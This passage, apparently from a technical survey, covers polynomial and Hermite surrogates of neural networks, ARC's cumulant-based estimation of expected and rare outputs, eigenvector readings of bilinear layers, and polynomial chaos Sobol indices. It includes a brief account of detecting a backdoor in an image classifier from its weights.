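| 6 | 1.197 | 0.0020 | 99.2% |

Odd-degree terms above degree 1 are zero because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \frac12x + \frac12|x|$ and $|x|$ is even. The quadratic term removes most of the error left by the linear fit. The error then falls more slowly as the degree increases, because approximating the kink more closely requires ever higher degrees.

Adding the fourth-degree term changes the coefficient of $x^2$ from 0.199 to 0.299, so a reported coefficient is incomplete without the degree of the surrogate.

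A polynomial that fits better on average can also fit worse in the tails. At $x = 5$, ReLU returns 5, the quadratic gives 7.69 and the fourth-degree polynomial gives −0.26. A standard normal input exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws, so errors there barely affect $R^2$. The quadratic also dips slightly below zero for some negative inputs.

The quadratic's $R^2$ of 96.7% holds only for a unit whose kink lies at the center of its inputs. Low-degree polynomials approximate rarely active units poorly. If a bias moves the mean of the pre-activation to −2, with standard deviation 1, the unit is active on 2.3% of inputs, and $R^2$ falls to 9% for the line and 35% for the quadratic. The percentages for individual units also don't carry over to their sum. The two-unit network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $|x|$, for which the best line explains none of the variance and the best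 quadratic explains about 88%.

### Quadratic surrogates with many inputs

Belrose and Rigg fit a quadratic in many inputs by appending all squares and pairwise products to the inputs and running ordinary least squares on the longer list. This requires averages such as $\mathbb{E}[\phi(y_i)x_kx_l]$, which involve three correlated normal variables. Their main theorem reduces any such average to integrals over one variable.

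Let $X, Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ be jointly normal. Regress each $Y_i$ on $X$ to get $Y_i = \alpha_i + \beta_iX + \varepsilon_i$, where the residual $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero and is independent of $X$. Substituting these expressions into $\mathbb{E}[g(X)Y_1\cdots Y_n]$ and multiplying out gives $3^n$ terms. Each is a constant times a power of $X$ times some residuals, and the residuals average out separately because they do not depend on $X$. What remains is a sum of one-variable integrals $\mathbb{E}[g(X)X^k]$ for $k$ from 0 to $n$. (The printed theorem stops at $n-1$, although the proof runs to $n$.)

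For $n=2$ there are nine terms. Four of them contain a single residual and vanish. The other five give

$$\mathbb{E}[g(X)Y_1Y_2] = \beta_1\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}[g(X)X^2] + (\alpha_1\beta_2+\alpha_2\beta_1)\,\mathbb{E}[g(X)X] + \big(\alpha_1\alpha_2+\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[g(X)],$$

with $\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2) = \operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2) - \operatorname{Cov}(X,Y_1)\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y_2)/\operatorname{Var}(X)$. The paper's version of this formula lacks the plus sign in the last bracket and so multiplies $\alpha_1\alpha_2$ by the covariance.

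A ReLU unit with two inputs shows that the sign matters. Let $u = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ independent and standard normal. Then $u$ is standard normal, and the least-squares quadratic for $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ is $0.199+0.5u+0.199u^2$. Expanding $u^2$ gives $x_1x_2$ a coefficient of 0.199. The theorem should give the same value for $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(u)x_1x_2]$, because $x_1x_2$ has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the other terms. Both $\alpha$'s are 0, both $\beta$'s are $1/\sqrt2$, and the residuals have covariance $-\frac12$. The corrected formula therefore gives $\frac12(0.798) - \frac12(0.399) = 0.199$. With the printed formula, the second term vanishes and the result is 0.399, twice the true value.

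### Gated linear units and Gaussian mixtures

Many recent language models use *gated linear units* (GLUs), which multiply an activation $\phi(Y)$ by $Z$, where $Y$ and $Z$ are linear functions of the input. When the inputs are normal, $Y$ and $Z$ are jointly normal, so Stein's lemma gives the mean output $\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y)Z]$. The covariance with an input $x_j$ requires $\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y)Zx_j]$, which is the theorem's case $n=2$. The misprint therefore affects even the linear surrogate of a GLU. A quadratic surrogate needs the case $n=3$.

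A single Gaussian describes few real data sets well, so Belrose and Rigg also allow a *Gaussian mixture*, in which each input comes from one of several normal distributions, for instance one per class. The law of total covariance splits $\operatorname{Cov}[f(x),x]$ into the average covariance within the components and the covariance between the component means of $f(x)$ and $x$. The formulas for a single Gaussian give both parts.

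The choice of input distribution can make a large difference. Suppose half the inputs to a ReLU lie very close to −2 and half very close to 2. The outputs are then about 0 or 2, and the line $1+0.5x$ fits them almost perfectly. A single normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives the line $0.80+0.5x$ and an $R^2$ of 73%. When even a Gaussian mixture describes the inputs badly, Belrose and Rigg suggest starting from the analytic polynomial and refining it by gradient descent on samples from the actual distribution.

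### What the computation costs

A surrogate of degree $n$ for $d$ neurons and $k$ inputs has about $dk^n$ parameters. With 10,000 neurons and 10,000 inputs, that is $10^{12}$ parameters at degree 2 and $10^{16}$ at degree 3. Belrose and Rigg conclude that degree 2 is the practical limit for networks with widths in the tens of thousands.

Solving for the coefficients can be harder still. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the covariance matrix of the squares and pairwise products has about 95 billion entries, which take up about 380 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. The time to solve a linear system grows with the cube of the number of features, which itself grows with the square of the number of inputs, $k$. The solve time therefore grows as $k^6$, so doubling the number of inputs multiplies it by 64.

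With standard normal inputs the problem disappears. The covariance matrix is then diagonal, with a 2 for every square and a 1 for every other feature, and each coefficient takes a single division. The same shortcut works for any single normal distribution, because a linear change of variables makes the inputs standard normal and turns quadratics into quadratics. Applying Stein's lemma twice then gives the whole surrogate without a linear solve. For one output with weight $w_i$ on hidden unit $i$,

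$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x)] + B(x-\mu) + \tfrac12\Big[(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}H(x-\mu) - \operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)\Big],\qquad H = W_1^{\mathsf T}\operatorname{diag}\big(w_i\,\mathbb{E}[\phi''(y_i)]\big)W_1,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For ReLU, $\mathbb{E}[\phi''(y_i)]$ is the density of the pre-activation at the kink, $p(m_i/s_i)/s_i$. A unit therefore adds curvature to the surrogate only if inputs often land near its kink.

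No such change of variables exists for a mixture. To fit quadratics under a mixture of handwritten-digit classes, Belrose and Rigg started from the standard normal solution and refined it on samples.

### Why the derivation stops at one hidden layer

Under normal inputs, the slopes of the best linear surrogate equal the network's average gradient, however many layers the network has. An analyst can estimate that average by sampling, but computing it from the weights is difficult in deeper networks because the closed forms rely on normal pre-activations, which only the first hidden layer is sure to have. A ReLU with a standard normal input returns exactly zero half the time, so the next layer receives inputs that are far from normal.

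A simple remedy is to treat the pre-activations of later layers as normal, but this can introduce error. For example, let $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with $x$ standard normal, feed a second ReLU through a weight of −1. Since $h$ is never negative, the second unit always returns 0. A normal distribution with the same mean as $h$ (0.399) and the same variance (0.341) puts about a quarter of its probability below zero, so the approximation gives a mean output of 0.086 instead of 0. The error is smaller in a wide layer with random weights, because each pre-activation is a sum of many weakly dependent terms and is therefore close to normal.

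### Carrying distributions through deeper networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has developed this remedy into a research program. ARC wants to estimate a network's average behavior, including the probability of rare and dangerous outputs, from the weights alone. The expected output is the constant term of a Hermite surrogate, so this is part of the same problem.

Gabriel Wu's thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), describes the general method. For each layer, the estimator computes exactly how the layer transforms a simple distribution, then replaces the complicated result with the closest member of a simple family. If the family is the normal distributions, the closest member is the one with the same mean and covariance as the result, and the method is called *covariance propagation*.

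The exact formula can be much better than sampling for rare events. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ is active with a probability of about $10^{-23}$ under a standard normal input. It would output zero on every input in any feasible sample, but the formula gives the probability immediately. Wu also tried simplified estimators of this kind on rare outputs of small language models. They did clearly better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for this.

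Another way to continue past the first step is to project onto polynomials repeatedly. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) describes an algorithm that does this to estimate the probability that a random point lies on the chosen side of each of several random planes. Each condition is a function that returns 1 or 0, and the probability is the average of their product. The algorithm multiplies in one condition at a time and projects the result back onto low-degree polynomials each time, using the Hermite basis for speed. It then averages the final polynomial exactly. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) applies related methods to random logic formulas and matrix permanents.

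For neural networks ARC went beyond covariances. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, track *cumulants*, a series of statistics that begins with the mean and the covariance. All cumulants from the third order on are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a layer's activations depart from one. A weight matrix transforms them exactly. At an activation function, the method combines the incoming cumulants with the function's Hermite coefficients. In the simplest case, two standard normal pre-activations with correlation $\rho$, the outputs of two ReLUs have covariance

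$$0.25\rho + 0.0796\rho^2 + 0.0066\rho^4 + \dots,$$

with the same numbers as in the table of variances above. Different units in a wide random network have correlations of around $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width, so a few terms suffice. A unit's correlation with itself is 1, and there the series converges slowly. Wu and colleagues treat such repeated indices separately, by also expanding powers of the activation function. When they removed this treatment and a related correction, the error no longer fell as the width grew.

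With both in place, and cumulants up to order $K$, the mean squared error falls as $1/n^K$. Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, their best algorithm reaches a sufficiently small target error with about $n$ times less computation than sampling. In tests on random ReLU networks of width 256, it beat sampling at equal computation by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, it fell behind sampling once $K$ reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the unoptimized code often takes longer to run than sampling.

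The cumulant method again did well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it on networks with four hidden layers to estimate the probability that a unit in the last hidden layer exceeds 3. Sampling 5,695 inputs is useless for estimating probabilities well below 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, the cumulant method had a relative error under 30% at probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

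The estimates of the expected output are also differentiable, so good estimates could in principle yield a linear or quadratic surrogate of a deep network. The derivative of the expected output with respect to the input mean equals the average gradient, which is the slope of the best linear surrogate. Second derivatives likewise give the quadratic part. However, an accurate estimate of the expected output does not guarantee accurate derivatives.

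### Depth and training

Depth soon became the main obstacle. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) invited outsiders to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. Phase 1 used 32-layer networks of width 256. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations on sampling.

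*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes a method that carried means, second moments and a compressed version of the third-order cumulants through all 32 layers, with learned corrections. Its error was about four times that of quasi-Monte Carlo, a form of sampling with evenly spread points, for the same number of operations. The full set of third-order cumulants would have required 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire compute budget, and the compressed version reproduced it with an $R^2$ of only about 0.5 in the deeper layers. Given the true means and covariances at every layer, the same method would have beaten quasi-Monte Carlo by a factor of 4.7, so its weak point was the accuracy of the statistics it carried forward.

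*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, similarly reports that the gain from third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. An error in the mean stays about the same size as it passes through later layers, so errors accumulate over the whole depth.

The organizers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower (width 1,024, 16 layers), partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. This seems to have worked to some extent. The one-person team 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that it stood around tenth on the public leaderboard with a third-order cumulant method that used a quarter of the computing budget. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026.

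ARC's broader conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is that for any network, some method that uses the network's structure can match sampling with the same amount of computation, provided it is given a short explanation of that structure. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that a stronger version, in which such a method always beats sampling by a logarithmic factor, holds for several problems but is false in general, because an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The original principle remains open.

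All the network results above, apart from Gabriel Wu's, concern random weights, whereas a surrogate is normally meant to explain a trained network. Cumulant propagation assumes that higher-order departures from normality matter less, but training can make particular high-order departures important. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that an estimator for trained networks will need extra information about which departures to track, updated as training proceeds. The furthest it had got by November 2025 was partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained. For these networks, ARC proposed storing the Hermite coefficients and computing the cumulants of the output from them, but it had not yet found an efficient way to sum the resulting series.

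## Reading a quadratic surrogate through its eigenvectors

A quadratic surrogate with hundreds of inputs has too many coefficients to read one by one. The eigenvectors of its matrix sometimes condense them into a few patterns a person can inspect.

### From coefficients to directions

For a single output, write the surrogate as

$$g(x) = c + b^{\mathsf T}x + x^{\mathsf T}Qx .$$

The diagonal entry $Q_{ii}$ is the coefficient of $x_i^2$. The product $x_ix_j$ comes up twice when one multiplies out $x^{\mathsf T}Qx$, so $Q_{ij}$ and $Q_{ji}$ each hold half of its coefficient. An uneven split would define the same function, but the symmetric choice guarantees real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$. With eigenvectors of length 1,

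$$x^{\mathsf T}Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^{\mathsf T}x)^2 .$$

Each eigenvector is a direction in input space, and if the inputs are pixels, it can be viewed as an image. Moving away from zero along $v_i$ or $-v_i$ raises the quadratic part if $\lambda_i$ is positive and lowers it if $\lambda_i$ is negative.

For $x_1x_2$, the matrix has zeros on the diagonal and $\frac12$ off it. Multiplying it by $(1,1)$ gives $(\frac12,\frac12)$, so $(1,1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\frac12$. Likewise, $(1,-1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $-\frac12$. Starting from the origin, the product rises when the inputs move in the same direction and falls when they move in opposite directions. Adding $x_1^2+x_2^2$ doesn't change the eigenvectors but raises each eigenvalue by 1, to $\frac32$ and $\frac12$. The output then rises in every direction from the origin, three times as fast along $(1,1)$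 as along $(1,-1)$.

The curves of constant output are hyperbolas when the two eigenvalues have opposite signs and ellipses when they have the same sign. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) interpret these shapes as logical operations, in which two positive eigenvalues detect both directions together and eigenvalues of opposite sign detect one direction without the other.

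The linear part can change how the output behaves near zero, and the eigenvectors alone don't show this. The function $x_1x_2+x_1+x_2$ has the same matrix as $x_1x_2$, but it equals $(x_1+1)(x_2+1)-1$, so its center is at $(-1,-1)$. Starting from zero, a small step along $(1,1)$ raises the output and a small step in the opposite direction lowers it.

If the inputs are independent standard normals, the squares $(v_i^{\mathsf T}x)^2$ are independent and each has variance 2. The variance of the quadratic part is therefore $2\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, and dropping eigenvector $v_i$ removes $2\lambda_i^2$ of it. The eigenvectors depend on the units of the inputs. For example, the eigenvectors of $x_1x_2$ weight $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally. If $x_1 = 10z$, the same product is $10zx_2$, whose eigenvectors weight $z$ and $x_2$ equally. In the old units, these directions are $x_1/10 \pm x_2$. This is less of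 a problem for images, because pixels share a unit.

### Belrose and Rigg's digit classifier

Belrose and Rigg tested their surrogates on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer and saved copies of it at logarithmically spaced training steps. They fitted a linear and a quadratic surrogate to each copy. The input distribution was a Gaussian mixture whose components had the means and covariances of the ten digit classes. People find samples from such a mixture hard to tell from real MNIST images.

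The closed-form quadratic required too much computation under the mixture, so they fine-tuned the quadratics by gradient descent. They attribute the noise in their quadratic curves to this step. Squared error is a convex function of the coefficients, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one, and the result should be close to the best quadratic.

At the end of training, the quadratic explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Both surrogates improved during the first few hundred steps, which Belrose and Rigg had not expected. The linear surrogate's unexplained variance began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic's stayed nearly constant. Belrose and Rigg call this a "quadratic phase", in which the network learns to use second-order statistics of the images. They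 saw the same rise, but not the early improvement, when they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare class probabilities instead of raw outputs.

They had also predicted that the quadratic fit would worsen later. It ended above 95%, so any decline was at most a few percentage points.

In an extra-long training run, the linear coefficients and the top eigenvector for the digit 3 both began as noise and came to resemble a 3, the linear coefficients first. Both were clearest between steps 4,096 and 16,384. After that, the network started to overfit, and artifacts appeared in the eigenvector.

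In their last experiment, Belrose and Rigg tested whether the original network relies on the surrogate's directions. A singular value decomposition of the linear coefficients yields ten input directions, one for each dimension of the output, in order of importance. They subtracted the components along the leading directions from every test image and then ran the original network. Removing four directions brought its accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten, out of 784 input dimensions, brought it close to chance, although a person could still read the digits.

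The linear surrogate must fail this test because it gives every image the same scores without those ten directions. The ReLU network did not have to fail, but its drop in accuracy closely tracked that of both surrogates. This is good evidence that the linear surrogate found directions the network depends on. A control, such as removing the ten directions along which the images vary most, would strengthen that evidence. The experiment does not test the quadratic surrogate's eigenvectors, since all ten directions come from the linear coefficients.

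### What to compare 95% with

An $R^2$ above 95% does not show that the network learned a simple, nearly quadratic function, because a single ReLU unit with standard normal input reaches 96.7% before any training. A whole untrained network does about as well if it has no biases and its output weights are independent with mean zero. The best quadratic for a sum of units is the sum of their best quadratics, and the units' errors add up or cancel at random, just as their outputs do. The unexplained share therefore stays near 3.3% on average at any width. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) relies on the same near-quadratic behavior when it replaces the exact formula for how a ReLU layer transmits correlations with a quadratic approximation.

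For MNIST, the same network at initialization, tested on the same inputs, is a fairer baseline than 96.7%, because the inputs follow a mixture and the pre-activations need not center on the kink. Belrose and Rigg's curves partly supply this baseline, and they show the quadratic fit improving in the first few hundred steps. So training brought the network somewhat closer to a quadratic, but most of the 95% may come from the architecture.

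The quadratic phase has a similar problem. A ReLU unit whose pre-activation has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 is almost always active, so a line explains 99.5% of its variance and a quadratic explains 99.6%. If training moves the mean to 0, the line drops to 73% and the quadratic only to 97%. Shifting pre-activations toward zero would therefore worsen a network's linear fit and leave its quadratic fit nearly steady, whatever the network was learning. To test whether this shift accounts for the quadratic phase, one could redraw the weights at random while preserving each unit's pre-activation mean and standard deviation, and check whether the trained network is still closer to a quadratic than the random ones are.

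The eigenvalues may be more informative than $R^2$. An untrained network's quadratic part should have many eigenvalues of similar size, because its hidden units' weight vectors point in random directions. If a trained network has a few large eigenvalues and hundreds of negligible ones, the architecture alone cannot explain that concentration.

### High and low fidelity in language models

Belrose and Rigg suggest applying their method to the feedforward blocks of transformers. These blocks are MLPs or gated linear units, so the formulas apply, but real activations are far from normally distributed. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted linear surrogates by exact least squares to all 36 feedforward blocks in three small language models, using activations recorded on Wikipedia text. The $R^2$ ranged from 0.22 to 0.996 and sometimes differed greatly between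 neighboring blocks.

Whipp also computed $R^2$ separately for each output feature, and measured the rise in perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text, where lower is better) when the surrogate replaced the block:

| Block, counting from 0 | Overall $R^2$ | Median $R^2$ per feature | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
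| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 52 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 76 |

In block 1 of GPT-2, one output feature has about 100 times the median variance, so the overall $R^2$ mostly reflects how well the line fits that feature. The llama block has the highest overall $R^2$ in the table, yet replacing it does the most harm. (The original GPT-2 and llama models had perplexities of 64 and 41.) Evidently, a small error in an early block can do great damage in later blocks.

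*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) reports similar contrasts in larger models. Replacing any one block of GPT-2 Large with a linear map raised perplexity by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the same replacement raised perplexity by under 4% for each of blocks 7 to 15 and by 513% for block 0.

Quadratic terms helped less than the MNIST results might suggest. Whipp added a quadratic part of rank 16 to each linear surrogate. The median gain in $R^2$ was under 0.01, and the largest was 0.13. In GPT-2's most nonlinear blocks, where the linear surrogate left over 70% of the variance unexplained, the gain was at most 0.008. A full quadratic might do better, but with 768 inputs it has about 295,000 quadratic coefficients per output. Whipp sampled 15,000 to 30,000 text positions per block, too few to determine that many coefficients by ordinary least squares.

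### Networks that are exactly quadratic

These doubts about fidelity don't arise if the layer is itself quadratic. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed bilinear layers for this reason. A bilinear layer is a gated linear unit without the activation function, $P\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big)$, where $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication. For any output direction $u$, the matrix $Q$ can be computed directly from the weights, and its eigenvectors describe the layer exactly under every input distribution.

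In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were noticeably different from zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors matched strokes that a 5 lacks. On Fashion-MNIST, the eigenvectors responded to edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. The top eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical.

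The patterns were this clear only because Pearce and colleagues added random noise to the training images. Without it, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge, which is useful because it exposes overfitting that accuracy figures might not show. The effect of noise on the number of important eigenvectors is less clear, since more noise lowers the number according to the main text but raises it according to the appendix.

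Two further tests go beyond visual inspection. One used a puzzle in which an image's label depends on its similarity to a secret target (a particular handwritten 1) or to the target's negative. A bilinear model trained on this task had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector reproduced the target. The puzzle suits the method unusually well because a squared projection measures almost exactly this kind of similarity.

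In the other test, Pearce and colleagues built masks from the eigenvectors of one digit and added them to images of other digits. The masks lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and pushed predictions towards the digit they were built from. In the model trained without noise, a mask confined to the outer edge of the image was enough. Belrose and Rigg's experiment needs a control like the shuffled masks.

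### Eigenvectors in language models

A digit classifier has one output direction for each of the ten digits, but a middle layer of a language model has no such predefined directions. Pearce and colleagues used directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Training the autoencoder requires data, while the rest of the method needs only the model's weights.

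Pearce and colleagues' best example comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature activates when a negation such as "not" appears together with input features that favor negative words, and it then makes positive words more likely. Neither input has much effect alone. Two of the eigenvalues of the feature's matrix stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A product of two inputs, such as $x_1x_2$, has equal and opposite eigenvalues, and these two are nearly so, which means the layer computes something close to "negation times sentiment". The researchers say that they cherry-picked this example. The two eigenvectors together had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, so they account for at most 44% of its variance.

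More systematically, they approximated many features in three models of up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. The result depends heavily on the autoencoder. Training one 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, though its reconstruction error hardly changed. So how well a low-rank description works may depend as much on how well the autoencoder is trained as on the layer.

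Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues made the autoencoder itself quadratic and applied it to the activations of an ordinary language model, Qwen 3.5. Each feature is a quadratic function with its own matrix, and projecting activations onto the leading eigenvectors of that matrix gives a small map of a concept. In one of their hand-picked examples, the feature is positive for "for instance" and "for example" and negative for other uses of "for". The method doesn't require retraining the language model, but it describes only how the model represents text and doesn't explain how its layers compute.

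### Stacks of bilinear layers

In a deep bilinear network each layer has its own matrices, so the eigenvectors of one layer don't describe the whole network. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) studied a stack of three bilinear layers, which they call a χ-net, trained on photographs of house numbers. They found a change of coordinates inside the network that orders its dimensions by importance to the whole function, which let them delete about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy.

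In these coordinates the first two layers were mostly linear. Products with the constant input made up about 90% of the size of their interaction matrices. The eigenvectors of the last layer could therefore be mapped back to the pixels through the linear parts alone, and the results looked like digits. This would not work for a deep network with strong interactions in its early layers.

Exact formulas also make it possible to compare two networks without choosing test data. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define the similarity of two polynomial networks $f$ and $h$ as

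$$\operatorname{sim}(f,h) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)\cdot h(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|h(x)\|^2}},$$

with standard normal inputs, and compute it from the weights. It equals 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the weight-based similarity by training a house-number classifier with a backdoor that made it label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then compared copies of the model saved before and after the backdoor appeared, measuring how much more similar two copies were when they came from the same period than when they came from different periods. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a gap of only 0.09. The weight-based similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 for the score of the digit 9 alone. Comparing outputs on images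 with the diamond gave 0.62, but this requires already knowing the trigger. The weight-based method needs an earlier, clean copy for comparison, and it identifies the affected output but not the diamond.

### What bilinear networks lose

On the house numbers, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues describe the accuracy of χ-nets as equal to that of ReLU networks, but their own figures put it 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points lower at every depth from one to four layers. With three layers it was 85.4% against 87.3%. (A linear model managed 23%.)

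In language models, using bilinear layers only in the feedforward blocks appears to raise the loss slightly. Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU, the gated unit in many current models. With the same amount of data, the bilinear model had a final loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321, and SwiGLU needed 6% less data to match the bilinear result. With the same training time, the two losses were nearly equal.

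In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) also replaced attention, which moves information between words, with a polynomial version. At about 500 million parameters, bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about equally, and the fully polynomial model, which had about 10% more parameters, needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. The polynomial variants had done much worse in smaller models, perhaps because the training settings favored standard attention. Riggs estimates that polynomial attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention.

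The gated layers of an existing model can also be made quadratic. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the activation function from these layers in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 400 million tokens of further training. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than after ordinary training on the same text, and the gap was still shrinking. As with NN2Poly's weight limits, the readable formula describes the altered network, not the original.

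## Polynomial chaos and the sensitivity of the output to each input

An eigenvector usually mixes all the inputs, but engineers more often want to know how much of the variation in the output comes from a single input, alone or together with others. They can compute this from the squared coefficients of a *polynomial chaos expansion* (PCE). Fitting a PCE only requires querying the network, so the procedure is the same for any depth or activation function, though both affect how good the fit is.

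### Fitting the expansion

The analyst begins by choosing a distribution for each input. If the inputs are independent, this choice fixes the orthonormal basis, for instance Hermite polynomials for normal inputs or Jacobi polynomials for beta distributions, which cover a bounded interval. If $\alpha_i$ is the degree in input $i$, the expansion is

$$g(x)=\sum_{\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_p\le Q} w_\alpha\,\psi_{\alpha_1}(x_1)\cdots\psi_{\alpha_p}(x_p).$$

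The analyst then draws inputs from the chosen distribution, runs the network on them and solves for the coefficients by least squares. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate each coefficient directly with a sample mean, because the best $w_\alpha$ is the average of the network's output times the building block. But regression can be far more accurate for the same number of queries. For example, if $f = 4X_1 - 3X_2X_3$ with independent standard normal inputs, fitting a quadratic by regression recovers all ten coefficients exactly from ten queries, barring an unlucky draw. A sample mean over 1,000 queries would estimate the coefficient 4 with a standard error of about 0.2.

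The cap $Q$ limits the number of terms, but many of the remaining terms may be negligible. *Sparse polynomial chaos expansions and adaptive stochastic finite elements* (Blatman and Sudret, 2008) describes an algorithm that detects the significant coefficients automatically.

### From squared coefficients to Sobol indices

As before, the squared coefficients of the nonconstant terms add up to the variance. To isolate the effect of $X_1$, fix its value and average over the other inputs. Every building block that contains another input averages to zero, which leaves the constant and the blocks in $X_1$ alone. Their squared coefficients, divided by the total variance, give the *first-order Sobol index* of $X_1$. The *total Sobol index* also counts every interaction that involves $X_1$:

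$$S_i=\frac{\sum_{\text{only }\alpha_i>0} w_\alpha^2}{\sum_{\alpha\ne0}w_\alpha^2},\qquad T_i=\frac{\sum_{\alpha_i>0} w_\alpha^2}{\sum_{\alpha\ne0}w_\alpha^2}.$$

*Global sensitivity analysis using polynomial chaos expansions* (Sudret, 2008) introduced this method. In its examples, which had up to eight random inputs, the method took 100 to 1,000 times less computation than estimating the indices by Monte Carlo sampling. The saving matters most for slow simulations, for which Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret (2016) point out in *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis* that sampling is often impractical. It matters less for a trained network, which usually takes much less computation to run.

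For $4X_1-3X_2X_3$, both $X_1$ and $X_2X_3$ are terms in the Hermite basis. Their coefficients are 4 and −3, so the variance is $16+9=25$. $X_1$ accounts for 64% of it and the interaction between $X_2$ and $X_3$ for 36%. Neither $X_2$ nor $X_3$ contributes alone, because their product averages to zero when either one is fixed. The total indices for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 64%, 36% and 36%. They add up to 136% because the indices for $X_2$ and $X_3$ both include the whole interaction.

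NN2Poly ranked the interaction above $X_1$ on this same target because rescaling the inputs had changed the coefficients. Sobol indices do not depend on the inputs' units, and they rank $X_1$ first. They do depend on the inputs' means. If $X_3$ has mean 1 instead of 0, then $-3X_2X_3$ equals $-3X_2-3X_2(X_3-1)$, and the output variance becomes $16+9+9=34$. $X_1$ then accounts for 47% of the variance, the interaction for 26%, and $X_2$ alone for 26%, up from zero, even though the function has not changed.

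The shares always add up to 100% of the surrogate's variance, even when the surrogate fits poorly, so an index reported without an $R^2$ is hard to interpret. For example, the best linear surrogate of $4X_1-3X_2X_3$ is $4X_1$, which attributes all the variance to $X_1$ but has an $R^2$ of 64%. For a least-squares fit on the right distribution, multiplying each share by $R^2$ converts it into a share of the network's own variance, which is 64% for $X_1$ here.

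### Comparison with a gradient

The gradient of the same function is $(4,\,-3X_3,\,-3X_2)$, so it changes from one input to the next:

| Input | First-order index | Total index | Slope at (0, 0, 0) | Slope at (0, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 64% | 64% | 4 | 4 |
| $X_2$ | 0% | 36% | 0 | −6 |
| $X_3$ | 0% | 36% | 0 | −6 |

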